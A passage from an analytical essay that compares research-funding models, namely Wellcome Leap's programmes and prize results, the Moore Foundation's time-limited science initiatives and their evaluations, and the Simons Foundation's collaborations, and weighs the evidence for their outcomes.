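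But it doesn't show 80% accuracy, because Miao and colleagues measured the test by its AUC, or area under the curve. This is the chance that the test will rate a randomly chosen woman who goes on to have the condition as riskier than a randomly chosen woman who does not. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. In the second Cambridge group, the best model scored 0.740 for all the outcomes together, almost exactly what isthmin-2 scored alone. The highest score for any single outcome was 0.836, for women who had both conditions, but the plausible range ran from 0.687 to 0.986. This was also the rarest outcome, with only 25 cases in the original study.

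An AUC of 0.8 does not mean that a test is right 80% of the time. About 5% of the women in the first Cambridge group had one of the outcomes, so, as with 1kD's target, a forecast that everyone will be fine would score well, being right about 95% of the time. If a test caught 80% of the women at risk and cleared 80% of the others, then of every 1,000 women, it would flag 40 of the 50 who would develop a condition and 190 who would not. Such a test would have an AUC of about 0.88, assuming scores in the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. Under the same assumption, a test with an AUC of 0.740 could catch only about two-thirds of the women at risk while clearing two-thirds of the others. It would flag 34 of the 50 and about 310 others, so roughly one in ten of the women flagged would develop a condition.

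False alarms can undo the second half of Leap's goal. In a trial already under way in the second Cambridge group, Smith's team screens women at 36 weeks and tells only some of those at high risk about their result. According to the trial's entry in the ISRCTN registry, a woman with a wrong result may have labour induced unnecessarily. An alarm at 12 weeks would more likely lead to extra scans than to an early delivery, but nobody has yet run such a trial with the 12-week test.

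The study falls short of the claim in two other ways. Miao and colleagues did not cover gestational diabetes. *Metabolomic Identification of a Novel, Externally Validated Predictive Test for Gestational Diabetes* (Sovio, Clayton and colleagues, 2022) described a blood test for it from the same group, but the paper came out in April 2022, two months before In Utero's first deadline for applicants, so the test can't be a result of the programme. Leap may have newer, unpublished data. Miao and colleagues also left out pregnancies that ended in stillbirth, so their study cannot show whether the test predicts stillbirth itself.

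Even a perfect test alone would struggle to reach Leap's target of halving stillbirths. Wellcome Leap associates the conditions with roughly half of all stillbirths, so doctors would have to catch every case and prevent every resulting death. If they caught 80% of cases and saved every one of those babies, stillbirths would fall by 40%. The programme's other tools, such as a wearable tracker of the baby's movements, would have to achieve the rest of the reduction. Uzima, the new programme with the Gates Foundation, aims to halve stillbirths in selected countries within ten years, so In Utero's target is in effect still untested.

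Leap's money paid for the isthmin-2 analysis, and Smith told Sands that the scale of the support let his team track thousands of proteins through pregnancy. But the samples came from a study that began in 2008, and the second group began recruiting in 2020 with money from Wellcome itself, so the result came quickly partly because other people had done the slow work. Other researchers were also close behind or ahead. UW Medicine's *New blood test accurately predicts preeclampsia* reported in February 2025 that a test based on DNA from the placenta had 80% accuracy for pre-eclampsia that leads to early birth, and the University of Washington doesn't appear among In Utero's lead institutions. Leap probably brought the discovery forward, but the earlier sample collection and the progress elsewhere make it harder to believe that it would otherwise have taken 20 years.

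### Products without scores

For MCPsych, R3 and SAVE, Leap presents new products but no measurement against the goals. MCPsych, the depression programme, is the clearest case because its goals were so specific. Leap's *Multi-Channel Psych* states that 33% of depressed patients improve significantly on their first treatment, and that another 21% to 33% need between two and four attempts to recover. The goal was to double the number who get an effective treatment first time, to about 66%. But on Leap's figures, 66% is also the most that four attempts achieve. To meet the goal, MCPsych therefore had to find the right first treatment for every patient whom trial and error would eventually have helped, or else find new treatments.

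It was also meant to identify, with 80% accuracy, which patients would respond to treatment. Leap described this as consistent with mammograms, which miss 20% of cancers, but the two measures differ because accuracy also counts false alarms. The same confusion appeared four years later in the claim about the blood test. At the 2026 showcase, the company Eiro presented software that uses biological data to predict the best treatment for each patient. Wellcome Leap gives no figure for how often the predictions are right.

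SAVE's questions were whether surgical training could be shorter and better, and whether everyone who operates needs to be a doctor. Two of the four SAVE products on show, a simulator for keyhole surgery and a cheap, portable surgical kit, fit those questions. The other two, a home test for reproductive hormones and a bedside test for oxidative stress (a kind of chemical damage to cells), may be good products but have little to do with training surgeons.

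R3's two companies have built automated systems for making RNA continuously, which a network of small factories would need. The showcase did not establish whether that network exists. It also included no one from HOPE or Delta Tissue. Delta Tissue did fund serious scientists. *UCT's Dr Virginie Rozot awarded Wellcome Leap grant for TB research* (Vollenhoven and Gxolo, 2021) describes a project at the University of Cape Town on how the immune system responds to tuberculosis in the lymph nodes of the chest. Five years later, Leap has announced no comparable outcome for the programme as a whole.

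### Q4Bio: a prize that nobody won

Q4Bio is much easier to judge, because Leap wrote the rules before the teams ran their programs. Twelve teams started in 2023, according to IBM, and six reached the final phase. The Wellcome Sanger Institute, which worked with one of the finalists, said beforehand that the finalists would have 12 months to run their methods on real quantum computers.

According to the University of Oxford's *Sergii Strelchuk contributes to world first in quantum computing and genomics*, the $5 million prize, for beating the best ordinary computers, required around 100 to 200 qubits and a program between 100,000 and 10 million steps deep. The $2 million prize, for showing a clear path to doing so, required more than 50 qubits and a program 1,000 to 10,000 steps deep.

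The difference in depth matters because a quantum computer can make an error at every step. If each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong, a program with 1,000 steps will finish without an error about 37% of the time, while one with 100,000 steps will essentially never do so. Engineers can reduce or correct errors, but the grand prize still required a program at least ten times deeper than the smaller prize did.

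Nobody won the $5 million prize. Oxford, whose own team was a finalist, confirms this and explains that the requirements are still beyond current machines. Wellcome Leap's announcement (2026) describes both prizes but names only the winner of the smaller one, leaving readers to infer that the larger went unclaimed. Algorithmiq, a quantum software company working with IBM and the Cleveland Clinic, won the smaller prize and calls itself the "sole winner" (Algorithmiq, 2026). Leap therefore paid out $2 million of a possible $10 million.

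Algorithmiq's team used a quantum computer with an ordinary one to calculate how a light-activated cancer drug behaves after it absorbs light. This met the terms of the smaller prize, which did not require outperforming an ordinary computer. In its press release, the company nevertheless refers to "a clear path to commercially useful" quantum computing. That phrase is based on the only part of the prize rules that required an opinion.

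Oxford's team did not win a prize, although it used 117 qubits, well over the 50 required, to load the genetic code of the hepatitis D virus onto an IBM quantum computer. The code has about 1,700 letters, which an ordinary computer can store in 425 bytes. The hard part was turning it into instructions that a quantum computer could run, which the team says nobody had done before with a complete genome. Oxford does not explain which condition it missed.

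Leap also reports that some teams improved the methods that run on ordinary computers. These improvements are useful, but they also make a quantum advantage harder to show because quantum methods now have a higher standard to beat. Shihan Sajeed, the programme manager, said that the field now understands better "where quantum can create value, where it cannot". For $42 million, that is a respectable answer to the question Leap asked in 2023. This is also the only one of the eight programmes where an outsider can compare the result with the rule and reach the same verdict as Leap.

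### Who decides whether Leap has succeeded?

No independent evaluation of Leap or any of its programmes appears to be public. Leap says it has "met or exceeded all the goals set for the organization", but that claim comes from the text of the 2024 award, which 360Giving lists with Dugan as lead applicant, so Leap wrote it while applying for money. The goals were probably about building Leap rather than achieving medical results, since at least one programme, Q4Bio, still had almost two years to run.

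Wellcome is more modest. It writes that "not all goals will be achieved" and that failure is part of innovation. Its test for 2030 is "a small number of breakthroughs", which should change a field, transform how people deal with a health problem, arrive sooner, open up new research and attract further funding or development.

Wellcome doesn't make clear whether a breakthrough has to do all five. If one or two are enough, Leap has probably produced one already. Isthmin-2 has opened up new research, and the nonprofit Medicines360 has licensed Cambridge's blood markers, according to the MRC Biostatistics Unit. The mosaic-8 coronavirus vaccine, which Leap supported with a seedling, won further money from CEPI. If all five are required, none of the eight programmes has yet produced a breakthrough, since no hospital is reported to have changed how it treats patients because of them. That can take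 much longer than four years, as it did with O'Neill's mosquitoes.

Buchsbaum was also an insider, at the Gates Foundation, but he rated all the original Grand Challenges projects and published the totals. Leap has published nothing similar. Its 1kD, MCPsych and In Utero programmes had 42 lead researchers in total, and five products from those programmes appeared at the showcase. That could be a good rate for risky research, but Leap chose which teams to show. It also has not published a list of the projects it stopped, or the reasons, although stopping projects is supposed to be one of the model's main strengths.

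An evaluation could be done before 2030, and for 1kD it could be quite cheap. Any child assessed at their first birthday before autumn 2024 has now turned three. Wellcome could ask an outside statistician to take the forecasts from the playrooms, test the same children's executive function, and publish how many of the struggling children the forecasts had identified.

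## Ending on a fixed date: the Moore Foundation's science initiatives

The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation hires outsiders to evaluate its science initiatives, and several of the evaluations are public, including their criticisms. The foundation needs these evaluations because it intends every initiative to end, so its staff regularly have to decide whether to stop funding work that is going well.

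The Moores set up the foundation itself to last forever. Its endowment began as 175 million Intel shares and had grown to nearly $13 billion by the end of 2025, according to the foundation's *2025 Annual Report*. *Exit Strategies* (2017) notes that many permanent foundations have run time-limited initiatives since the late 1990s.

### How an initiative begins and ends

Moore Foundation staff look for a field that could move faster with more money. According to the foundation's *Our approach*, they ask whether the problem is important, whether the foundation can make a lasting difference that nobody else would make, whether the result is measurable, and whether the grants will strengthen one another. The board then approves a budget and a timeframe for reaching a set of goals. The foundation calls the last stage of an initiative "secure and exit", so protecting the results is part of the plan.

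Ed Penhoet, a former president of the Moore Foundation, thought a programme should have measurable outcomes within ten years. In a draft of the foundation's *Gordon and Betty Moore 20th anniversary annual report* (2020), he calls anything less too short and says anything more "becomes too abstract".

The Moore Foundation usually aims to strengthen a scientific field and counts a discovery as a result in itself, whereas DARPA sets targets and milestones. Jon Kaye, a programme director at the foundation, compares its approach to "adding gasoline to the kindling" in Inside Philanthropy's *How a Major Research Funder Decided to Wrap Up its Longest-Running Science*. Scientists keep control of their questions. The foundation's awards in quantum physics, for instance, let them follow directions "of their own choosing", according to Arizona State University's *Emergent Phenomena in Quantum Systems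 Initiative*.

Staff can also stay much longer than at DARPA. Aileen Lee joined the foundation as a programme officer in 2002 and is now its president. The closest precedent for the foundation's approach is probably Warren Weaver, who also backed a young field and people he trusted. The Moore Foundation adds a time-limited budget and evaluators.

### Seventeen years of marine microbes

The foundation began its Marine Microbiology Initiative in 2004. Ocean microbes produce half the planet's oxygen, but scientists knew little about most of them, partly because few species will grow in a laboratory. With sequencing technology from the Human Genome Project, scientists could instead read genes straight from seawater. Researchers were already piecing together money from several government agencies, so when Kaye says the foundation was "the only funder in this area" at first, this must mean the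 only dedicated one.

The foundation paid for individual scientists, mixed teams, instruments, shared data and genetic tools. In one round, 16 scientists won up to $35 million over five years, or about $2.2 million each, according to *Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation*, a page from the University of Hawaii's ocean science school (SOEST). In a 2012 blog post, *People not Projects*, a grantee credits these investigator awards with much of the foundation's success in helping to "revolutionize marine microbiology". The grantee admits to being biased but can point to an earlier Moore project that produced about a dozen papers and several programs for analysing DNA from mixtures of microbes.

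The work on genetic tools came closest to a directed programme, because the foundation named an obstacle and set a short deadline, much as Wellcome Leap later would. Biologists usually find out what a gene does by switching it off and watching what changes, but nobody knew how to do that for most marine microbes. The foundation put $8 million over two years into developing methods, with more than 100 scientists at 33 institutions (Moore Foundation, 2015).

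In 2011 the board approved a second phase and raised the initiative's budget by $105 million. The plan listed ten outcomes to reach by 2015, with follow-ups for 2019. The overall goal was to establish "a new paradigm" by finding the principles that govern how marine microbes interact and how nutrients move among them. That goal is harder to evaluate than the dated outcomes because whether a field has a new paradigm is largely a matter of opinion.

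Science-Metrix's *Evaluation of the Marine Microbiology Initiative* (2018) drew on site visits, publication data, a survey of grant-holders and a panel of experts. According to Inside Philanthropy, it found that the initiative had met its goals and rated it very highly. Surveying only grant-holders tends to bias results in the funder's favor, though the publication data and the panel offer some protection against that.

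The evaluators found a "well-founded perception of exclusivity". The awards were large, many went to previous recipients, and outsiders found the selection process hard to follow. Some interviewees worried that the foundation had divided the field into "haves" and "have-nots". Kaye replied that the foundation's job was to move a chosen topic forward, and that it couldn't support everyone. That is a fair description of the strategy, but it meant that a fairly small group received the money and would all lose it at about the same time.

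The expert panel recommended that the foundation keep building on the advances, but the foundation decided to close the initiative because it had met its goals, other funders (including the Simons Foundation and the National Science Foundation) had moved in, and the foundation had other uses for the money. It told grantees in December 2018 and continued paying until 2021. As the initiative wound down, Moore Foundation staff projected that its spending would total more than $250 million over 17 years.

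Virginia Armbrust, an oceanographer at the University of Washington who had received Moore money for years, said the grants had let her "dream big" and that grantees had plenty of warning. "They can't do this forever," she said. Armbrust also had funding from Simons, the National Science Foundation and NASA, so the news was easier for her to accept than it might have been for a young scientist with only a Moore grant.

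In February 2019 the Moore Foundation (2019) announced a successor initiative, committing $140 million over nine years to research on aquatic symbiosis, meaning the ways microbes live with one another and with larger organisms in the sea and in fresh water. That is about $16 million a year, and the old initiative had cost about $15 million a year, so ending it freed almost no money for distant subjects. The research topic changed, but some of the same institutions moved to the new initiative. The Moore Foundation gave the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution a grant in 2019 to preserve the old initiative's data, and another in 2020 for tools to study symbiosis.

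### Quantum materials, renewed twice

The foundation's other long-running initiative, Emergent Phenomena in Quantum Systems (EPiQS), began in 2013 with $90 million to spend by 2019 on research into quantum materials. These are solids in which electrons act together in ways that nobody could predict from the behavior of a single electron. In a superconductor, for example, electricity flows with no resistance. So far this has required extreme cold or enormous pressure, and a material that superconducted in ordinary conditions could carry power across a country without losses.

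American researchers in the field were short of funding and good samples, according to RTI International's *External Evaluation of the Emergent Phenomena in Quantum Systems Initiative* (2018). Federal grants had not kept up with costs, and some agencies wanted quick results they could count. Physicists can't study a new material until someone makes a clean piece of it, and IBM and AT&T's Bell Labs, which had been important suppliers, had left the field in the 1990s. People who specialised in making materials found it hard to get jobs in physics departments.

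The foundation therefore paid the makers, the experimenters and the theorists at the same time. These are the awards RTI International counted:

| Award | Number | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Theory centres | 6 | Two to four new postdoctoral researchers a year at each university |
| Experimental investigators | 19 | Ambitious research by scientists with strong records |
| Materials synthesis investigators | 12 | Leading makers of samples, who also share them |
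| Materials synthesis fellows | 4, with 2 more later | Junior faculty who make materials |
| Equipment | 5 | Major new instruments and facilities |
| Rapid response | 5 | Very risky ideas that came up between competitions |
| Community building | 4 | Visits, workshops and meetings |

The makers supply the experimenters, whose measurements give the theorists something to explain. The theorists can then suggest what to make next. A Wellcome Leap manager would write these links into the contracts. The foundation instead required its investigators to spend three to five days together each summer and left them to find their own partners. Many did, and they told RTI International that they probably wouldn't have met those partners otherwise. A staff of three ran the initiative.

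RTI International worked on its evaluation from June 2017 to March 2018 and heard from more than 150 people. Almost all the postdoctoral researchers who had moved on had found permanent research jobs. Leaders of physics departments said the awards had made it easier to hire people who make materials, because the foundation's money covered part of the cost of a new laboratory. Nearly all the grantees said their awards had helped them win funding elsewhere.

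Much of this evidence comes from grantees' accounts of their own grants, so it doesn't show how equally good scientists did without one. RTI International acknowledged that there were arguably such scientists outside the initiative. Tracking a group of them would have made the evaluation much stronger.

The publication figures show the risk of judging a programme after three years. Scientists credited EPiQS in 3 papers in 2014, 72 in 2015, 169 in 2016 and 247 in 2017, more than in the previous three years combined. If the foundation had stopped in the summer of 2016, as a DARPA-length programme would have, it would have judged the initiative before most of these papers existed.

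Even four years was too short to judge the main aim, "transformative change". RTI International said only that some results might prove transformative. One of the strongest candidates came in 2018, when Pablo Jarillo-Herrero of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an EPiQS investigator, and colleagues reported that two sheets of graphene (carbon one atom thick) can superconduct if one is slightly twisted against the other. The Moore Foundation (2025) says this started a new field of research. Federal agencies also support EPiQS scientists, so it is hard to know how much credit the foundation deserves.

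RTI International mainly recommended that the foundation not end EPiQS in 2019 without a follow-on programme. Nearly everyone RTI interviewed thought leaving would look like a "vote of no confidence" in the field, and RTI warned that this could cancel out the initiative's achievements. It also thought the foundation could add a moderate number of grantees without losing quality, and take a few chances on able researchers at less prestigious universities. It advised the foundation to keep funding individuals rather than research centres, because scientists could then choose their own collaborators with less paperwork.

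The foundation renewed EPiQS for six years with another $95 million, according to the University of Maryland's *Continued funding for quantum materials science*. In September 2025, after a further outside evaluation, it committed $230 million over ten more years. If the initiative stops in 2035, it will have lasted 22 years and cost about $415 million. From 2029, a national programme for postdoctoral researchers will replace the theory centres, which went to six to eight universities. The foundation says this will let more institutions benefit, in an explanation reproduced by the grants site Granted AI. The change partly addresses the complaint about exclusivity.

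### What the universities kept

One initiative the foundation did leave was Data-Driven Discovery, a $60 million, five-year effort started in 2013 to help scientists use very large amounts of data. Fourteen researchers received $1.5 million each, according to Dataconomy's *Data Science Research Gets $21M Stimulant with the Moore Foundation's Grant* (2014). The foundation also joined the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation in a $37.8 million experiment to build data science centres at New York University, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Washington.

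Universities reward papers, so a researcher who writes software that a hundred colleagues depend on may struggle to get a permanent job. The centres were trying to fix this. Katz (2019), in *Evaluation of the Moore-Sloan Data Science Environments*, found that the grants let the universities try out posts they normally have difficulty funding. The best arrangement was four or five data scientists with doctorates who spent most of their time running the centre's programmes. They were under less pressure to publish than postdoctoral researchers and tended to see the job as longer-term. Over three years the centres reported 1,200 papers and 200 pieces of software, nearly all of it public.

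All three centres outlived their grants, but the foundations had picked universities likely to keep them going. They wrote to 15 universities, shortlisted six and chose three after visits, looking above all for commitment to the idea. An average university might well have closed its centre when the money ran out.

It is less clear how many of the new jobs lasted. Katz stopped collecting data in May 2018, when the grants were still running and all three universities were trying to keep the jobs. Micaela Parker, who coordinated the three centres, later launched the Academic Data Science Alliance, a network that still connects people in the field. One difficulty she lists in *Academic Data Science* is "creating (and filling)" staff posts that don't belong to any one laboratory. Katz also found that professors drifted away from the centres unless they had an office there or supervised one of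 the researchers.

The quantum initiative's postdoctoral researchers had an easier time, because universities already employ physics professors and know how to pay them. A data scientist who serves a whole campus needs a new kind of job, and a temporary grant can create one without giving anyone a reason to pay for it afterwards. The Software Sustainability Institute's *So you want to start a data science institute* says that "a sustainable institute depends on sustaining the people within it." Software also needs continued support, since two hundred public programs are useful only as long as someone fixes them when other software changes.

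In 2018, an outside evaluation and expert panel found that funding for data science had changed a great deal since the initiative began. The foundation spent the initiative's remaining money on securing its gains and planned to close it in 2021, three years after its original five-year term ended.

### A telescope is harder to leave

The foundation made a very different commitment to the Thirty Meter Telescope, pledging $200 million towards its construction in 2007. The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the University of California led the project, and other countries, including Japan, India and Canada, later joined. The telescope was to be built on Mauna Kea, a mountain in Hawaii that many Native Hawaiians regard as sacred, and protesters blocked construction in 2015 and again in 2019. In 2025, with the telescope still unbuilt, the US National Science Foundation decided to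 move ahead with a rival, the Giant Magellan Telescope in Chile.

If the Moore Foundation had stopped funding marine microbiology after ten years instead of 17, the discoveries from those ten years would have remained. A half-built telescope produces no discoveries. The telescope's partners have also planned around one another's promises, so if one large donor withdraws, the others may have to give up too.

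The difficulty comes from the telescope, not the type of grant. From 2002 to 2016 the foundation also funded Caltech through a large commitment of 29 separate grants, each between $1 million and $28 million. That commitment ended without trouble because each grant paid for something useful by itself. A donor who wants to build one big thing could promise the money only if construction starts by a certain date. This protects the donor from waiting for decades, but it also tells opponents how long they need to delay construction.

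### Is the date worth having?

The best argument for an end date is that it frees money for new work. The foundation's science grants totaled about $2.35 billion between 2001 and 2025, or about $94 million a year. At $15 million a year each, six initiatives like the marine one would use nearly all of that annual amount. If the foundation had kept funding its early initiatives indefinitely, it might never have funded quantum materials or the green chemistry initiative it launched in 2025.

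In practice, the foundation moves its end dates. Data-Driven Discovery ran past its five years, the marine initiative's second phase was meant to finish in 2019, and EPiQS should have ended seven years ago. The foundation stops an initiative on its end date unless somebody can make a good case for continuing. That is still valuable, since most organisations continue until somebody makes a good case for stopping.

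But the possibility of renewal makes endings more damaging. Because the foundation sometimes stays past the announced date, other funders and young scientists can interpret its departure as a judgment on the field, as people told RTI International they feared. A foundation can reduce this damage by explaining its reasons, as Kaye did for marine microbiology, though not everyone will believe the explanation.

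The departure of IBM and Bell Labs in the 1990s shows how bad an unplanned exit can be. Nobody took over making samples on the same scale, and American physicists were still short of them when the foundation arrived about two decades later. The foundation then had to pay to rebuild a skill that had once been common in the country.

Outside reviewers can't settle by themselves whether an initiative should end, because specialists rarely advise a donor to leave their field. The experts on marine microbes and the evaluators of EPiQS both favoured continuing, and a foundation that always took such advice would seldom end an initiative. A better test is whether other funders have arrived. They had in marine microbiology and data science, and the foundation left both. RTI International found in 2018 that federal agencies had made quantum materials a priority but had little new money for them, and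 the foundation stayed in that field. The test also fits the foundation's practice of asking, before it starts an initiative, whether the work would happen without it.

Even after a well-timed exit, someone has to pay for data, software and salaries. The grant to Woods Hole for preserving marine data is a cheap and sensible answer to part of this problem, and Armbrust's few years of notice are another. Salaries are harder to cover. A funder could ask a university to pay a rising share of each new post from the first year until it covers the full cost. If the university refuses, the funder learns in the first year rather than the fifth that the job will end with the grant.

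## Letting scientists direct: the Simons Foundation's collaborations

The Simons Foundation asks scientists to propose the problem they will work on together, whereas the Moore Foundation chooses a field and lets scientists follow their own questions within it. The Simons Collaborations in mathematics and the physical sciences pay researchers at several universities to work on one fundamental problem for four to seven years, with one of the researchers as director. This is closer to investigator-initiated research than to a directed programme, but unlike an ordinary grant, it gives someone the job of making separate groups work together.

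### From a letter of intent to year seven

The foundation's latest call closed on 29 October 2026. According to Carleton University's *Simons Collaborations in Mathematics and the Physical Sciences*, the call offers up to $2 million a year for four years, or $8 million total, with a possible extension of up to three years. Applicants need a question in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science on which a recent development has opened a new direction.

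The would-be director first sends a letter of intent naming a core group of investigators. The foundation invites some applicants to write full proposals, reviews them, and may ask teams to present their plans in New York. Its calls don't name the reviewers, but the seven mathematicians and theoretical physicists on the advisory board of the division that runs the programme, listed in the Simons Foundation's *2025 Annual Meeting* (2025), presumably have a say. UC Santa Cruz's *Two Open Calls* (2025) lists the previous round's deadlines as 29 October 2025 for letters and 1 July 2026 for decisions. That is 245 days, more than three times as long as Wellcome Leap takes from abstract to decision.

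The director must have a tenured post at an American or Canadian university. The other investigators need tenured or tenure-track posts but can work in most countries, and companies can't receive any of the money. The grant can pay for postdoctoral researchers, students, meetings and a month of each investigator's summer salary. It can also cut the director's teaching to one course a semester, according to Grantable's *Simons Collaborations in Mathematics and the Physical Sciences Grant*. So the director is still a professor with a laboratory or group to run, unlike a DARPA programme manager, who has left theirs.

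Members meet at the foundation for two days every year. Under the 2019 call, reproduced in the University of Guelph's *Simons Collaborations in Mathematics and Physical Sciences 2020*, the foundation evaluates a collaboration's scientific impact at its fourth annual meeting and then decides whether to extend the grant. The call does not include a separate site review, although the foundation can visit any grantee and make later payments depend on what it finds. The foundation pays nothing beyond year seven. One mathematics collaboration announced in *The Simons Foundation Renews the Collaboration* that it had won $6 million in 2021 to continue until August 2024. A group that wins the maximum and renews on those terms gets $14 million over seven years, less than a third of what Leap typically spends on a programme in three years.

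The arrangement also takes few staff to administer, because the directors do most of the managing. In 2025 the division had six staff, two of whom mainly organised events, and the team also handled 560 applications for travel money and 154 for sabbaticals.

### Many methods, one checkerboard

The Simons Foundation (2014) launched its Collaboration on the Many Electron Problem to find better ways of calculating how interacting electrons behave, which determines whether a material is a metal, an insulator or a superconductor. Physicists know the equations but can't solve them exactly for more than a few electrons, so different groups had developed different approximations but had rarely tried them on the same problem. Steven White of the University of California, Irvine, one of the scientists involved, said the collaboration addressed "issues that are often neglected".

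The groups chose a test called the Hubbard model, which the physicist Thomas Schäfer told the Simons Foundation (2021) is to this field "what the fruit fly is to biology". The model is an endless checkerboard on which electrons hop between neighbouring squares and repel each other only when they share a square. Each square can be empty, hold one electron of either spin, or hold two. With four possibilities per square, a board of six squares by six has 4^36 arrangements, or nearly five billion trillion, and a quantum calculation has to deal with all of them at once.

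Nobody has an exact solution for the two-dimensional Hubbard model. *Solutions of the Two Dimensional Hubbard Model* (LeBlanc, Antipov and colleagues, 2015) therefore compared the results of about ten methods, with repulsion ranging from weak to strong. The methods make different kinds of approximation, so they are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. Results on which they agreed became benchmarks for testing new methods, and disagreements showed physicists which conditions they could not yet solve. The paper had 25 authors and appeared about 14 months after the collaboration's launch.

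In 2017 members of the collaboration ran some 20 methods on an endless chain of hydrogen atoms, which is closer to a real material. They also used agreement between methods to settle a question about the Hubbard model. Many physicists had hoped that its simplest version would explain why some copper compounds superconduct at relatively high temperatures. In *Absence of Superconductivity in the Pure Two-Dimensional Hubbard Model*, Qin, Chung and colleagues found that it doesn't superconduct in the relevant conditions. To explain the copper compounds, theorists now have to add something to the model.

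The benchmark is good evidence that the collaboration was useful, because outsiders can check the numbers. The foundation also set up a permanent Center for Computational Quantum Physics in 2017 (Philanthropy New York, *Antoine Georges to Lead New Center for Computational Quantum Physics*, 2017). Georges had led one of the collaboration's groups, and the collaboration's director, Andrew Millis, is now the centre's co-director. This is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the foundation was impressed by work it had paid for.

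### Two fields that didn't talk

It from Qubit, which began in 2015, had a different problem. Quantum information theory, the mathematics behind quantum computers, had turned out to be useful for understanding gravity. In 2006 Shinsei Ryu and Tadashi Takayanagi had proposed that, in certain model universes, the entanglement between two parts of a quantum system (roughly, how strongly they are linked) is proportional to the area of a surface in a space with gravity. Physicists could then use tools for studying information to answer questions about space. But researchers in the two fields remained "separated by significant barriers to communication and collaboration", according to the Simons Foundation's *It From Qubit*.

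The collaboration's first task was therefore to bring them together in person. In July 2016 it held a combined workshop and summer school at the Perimeter Institute in Canada. Canadian Innovation Space's *In search of a common language* reports that 180 researchers came, many more than the organisers had first expected, and that far more had applied. By the final meeting, the members were discussing wormholes, what happens to information that falls into a black hole, and space as a kind of error-correcting code.

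There are signs that the mixture lasted. ORAU, a consortium that manages research programmes for the US government, lists a project in *Cosmos and Quibits Abstracts* that joins gravity theorists with people who build quantum devices. Patrick Hayden of Stanford, one of its investigators, later co-organised It from Qubit's 2021 annual meeting. The *Snowmass white paper* (2022), written for a planning exercise by American particle physicists, treats quantum information as a tool for studying gravity and also describes how quantum information benefits in return. But Matthew Headrick, who organised the 2021 meeting with Hayden, co-wrote the paper, so it is partly the collaboration's view of itself. The Simons Foundation's *It from Qubit and the Gravity of a Quantum Universe* (2022), which says the members had "made a solid case" for their approach, is also partly a self-assessment.

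It is hard to say how much of this the collaboration caused, because the main idea was nine years old when the funding began and physicists were already moving towards it. It from Qubit most likely sped them up and gave young researchers a place to learn both subjects. Seven years of funding would be a reasonable price for that. No outside evaluation like the Moore Foundation's appears to be public for either collaboration.

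### Twenty-one kinds of unfairness

The collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness began in 2020, directed by Omer Reingold, a computer scientist at Stanford. Courts, banks and hospitals were using algorithms to make predictions about people, and researchers disagreed about what would make those predictions fair. The Simons Foundation (2021) traces much of the interest in this question to an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica of COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Soon afterwards, researchers at Cornell and Harvard proved that in most circumstances such software can't satisfy two common definitions of fairness at once. In 2018 a conference speaker listed 21 definitions.

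The conflict is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose that 500 of every 1,000 people in one group will reoffend, and 200 of every 1,000 in another. An algorithm catches 80% of future offenders in both groups and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else, so its error rates are equal. In the first group it flags 400 people correctly and 100 wrongly, so a flag is right 80% of the time. In the second it flags 160 correctly and 160 wrongly, so a flag is right half the time. A judge who treats all flags alike will be too harsh on the second group. If the designers adjust the algorithm until its flags are equally accurate in both groups, the error rates will no longer be equal.

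Reingold and three colleagues had proposed a partial answer, "multicalibration", in 2018, before the collaboration began. It requires that if an algorithm gives people a 30% risk, about 30% of them reoffend, and that this hold within every group a computer could feasibly pick out from the data, including small and overlapping ones. Reingold and others later proved that one such predictor can serve many users who care about different errors, without retraining. This is an advance, but it extends one definition of fairness and doesn't remove the conflict with equal error rates.

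The organisers seem well aware of the limits. *Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting 2022*, the Simons Foundation's announcement of their first annual meeting, warns that partial models "carry the risk of legitimizing discrimination". For example, a company could satisfy the easiest definition and call its product fair. The foundation has scheduled another meeting for February 2027, more than six years after the launch, so it has evidently extended the collaboration beyond its first term.

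### A physics of learning

In 2025 the foundation started a collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation, directed by the Stanford physicist Surya Ganguli. Engineers know how to train large neural networks but can't explain well why the training works, and the collaboration's members want to find principles that explain it. They propose to treat AI as "a complex physical system" and to study how the data is structured, how networks represent it, and how learning unfolds over time.

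One question is how networks scale. A network's error often falls as a power of the amount of training data. If the error is proportional to N^(-0.1), where N is the number of examples, halving it takes about 1,000 (2^10) times as much data. Physicists have long explained such laws in materials. With a theory that predicted the exponent from the data alone, engineers could work out what a larger network could do before they paid to train it.

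The collaboration has 22 lead investigators, according to OneNeuro (2025), a neuroscience initiative at Johns Hopkins University. If it receives the maximum award, they will have an average of about $91,000 a year each, including overheads, which might pay for one postdoctoral researcher. That isn't enough to train a model anywhere near the size of a frontier lab's. Company researchers can take part, and one from Google spoke at the 2026 annual meeting, but the foundation can't pay their employers. The collaboration is little more than a year old and has not published a summary of results. Its stated goal for the 2026 meeting was mostly to build a new international research community.

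The foundation had funded similar work before. With the National Science Foundation, it supported collaborations to develop mathematical tools for understanding "the success and limitations of deep learning", according to the Flatiron Institute's *Simons Collaboration on Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning Annual Meeting* in 2021. Four years later, Ganguli's group still described AI as a black box. This may only be because the subject is hard and the networks had changed enormously. But a DARPA director considering the new programme would have asked what the old one had found.

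### What a director can and can't do

Under the call, a collaboration director looks much like a programme manager, setting the scientific agenda and taking responsibility for "deciding on research directions and personnel as the collaboration evolves". The foundation's general grant rules, in its *Policies & Procedures*, give the director much less discretion.

| Decision during the work | Simons director | ARPA-style programme manager |
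|---|---|---|
| Drop a member | Can change other staff freely, but the foundation replaces a lead investigator only in rare cases, at the university's request | Can end a performer's funding at a go/no-go decision |
| Change the goal | Can adjust the approach; needs the foundation's written approval to change the approved aims | Can change milestones; would probably need superiors to approve a new overall goal |
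| Move money | Can shift it between budget categories; would probably need approval to shift it between universities | Can give a stalled team's budget to a better one |

Each lead investigator reports to the foundation separately, and each university accounts for its own share. A director who thinks a member has lost interest can stop building the meetings around that person's work, but can't stop the payments. The director has the most power before the award, when choosing whom to include.

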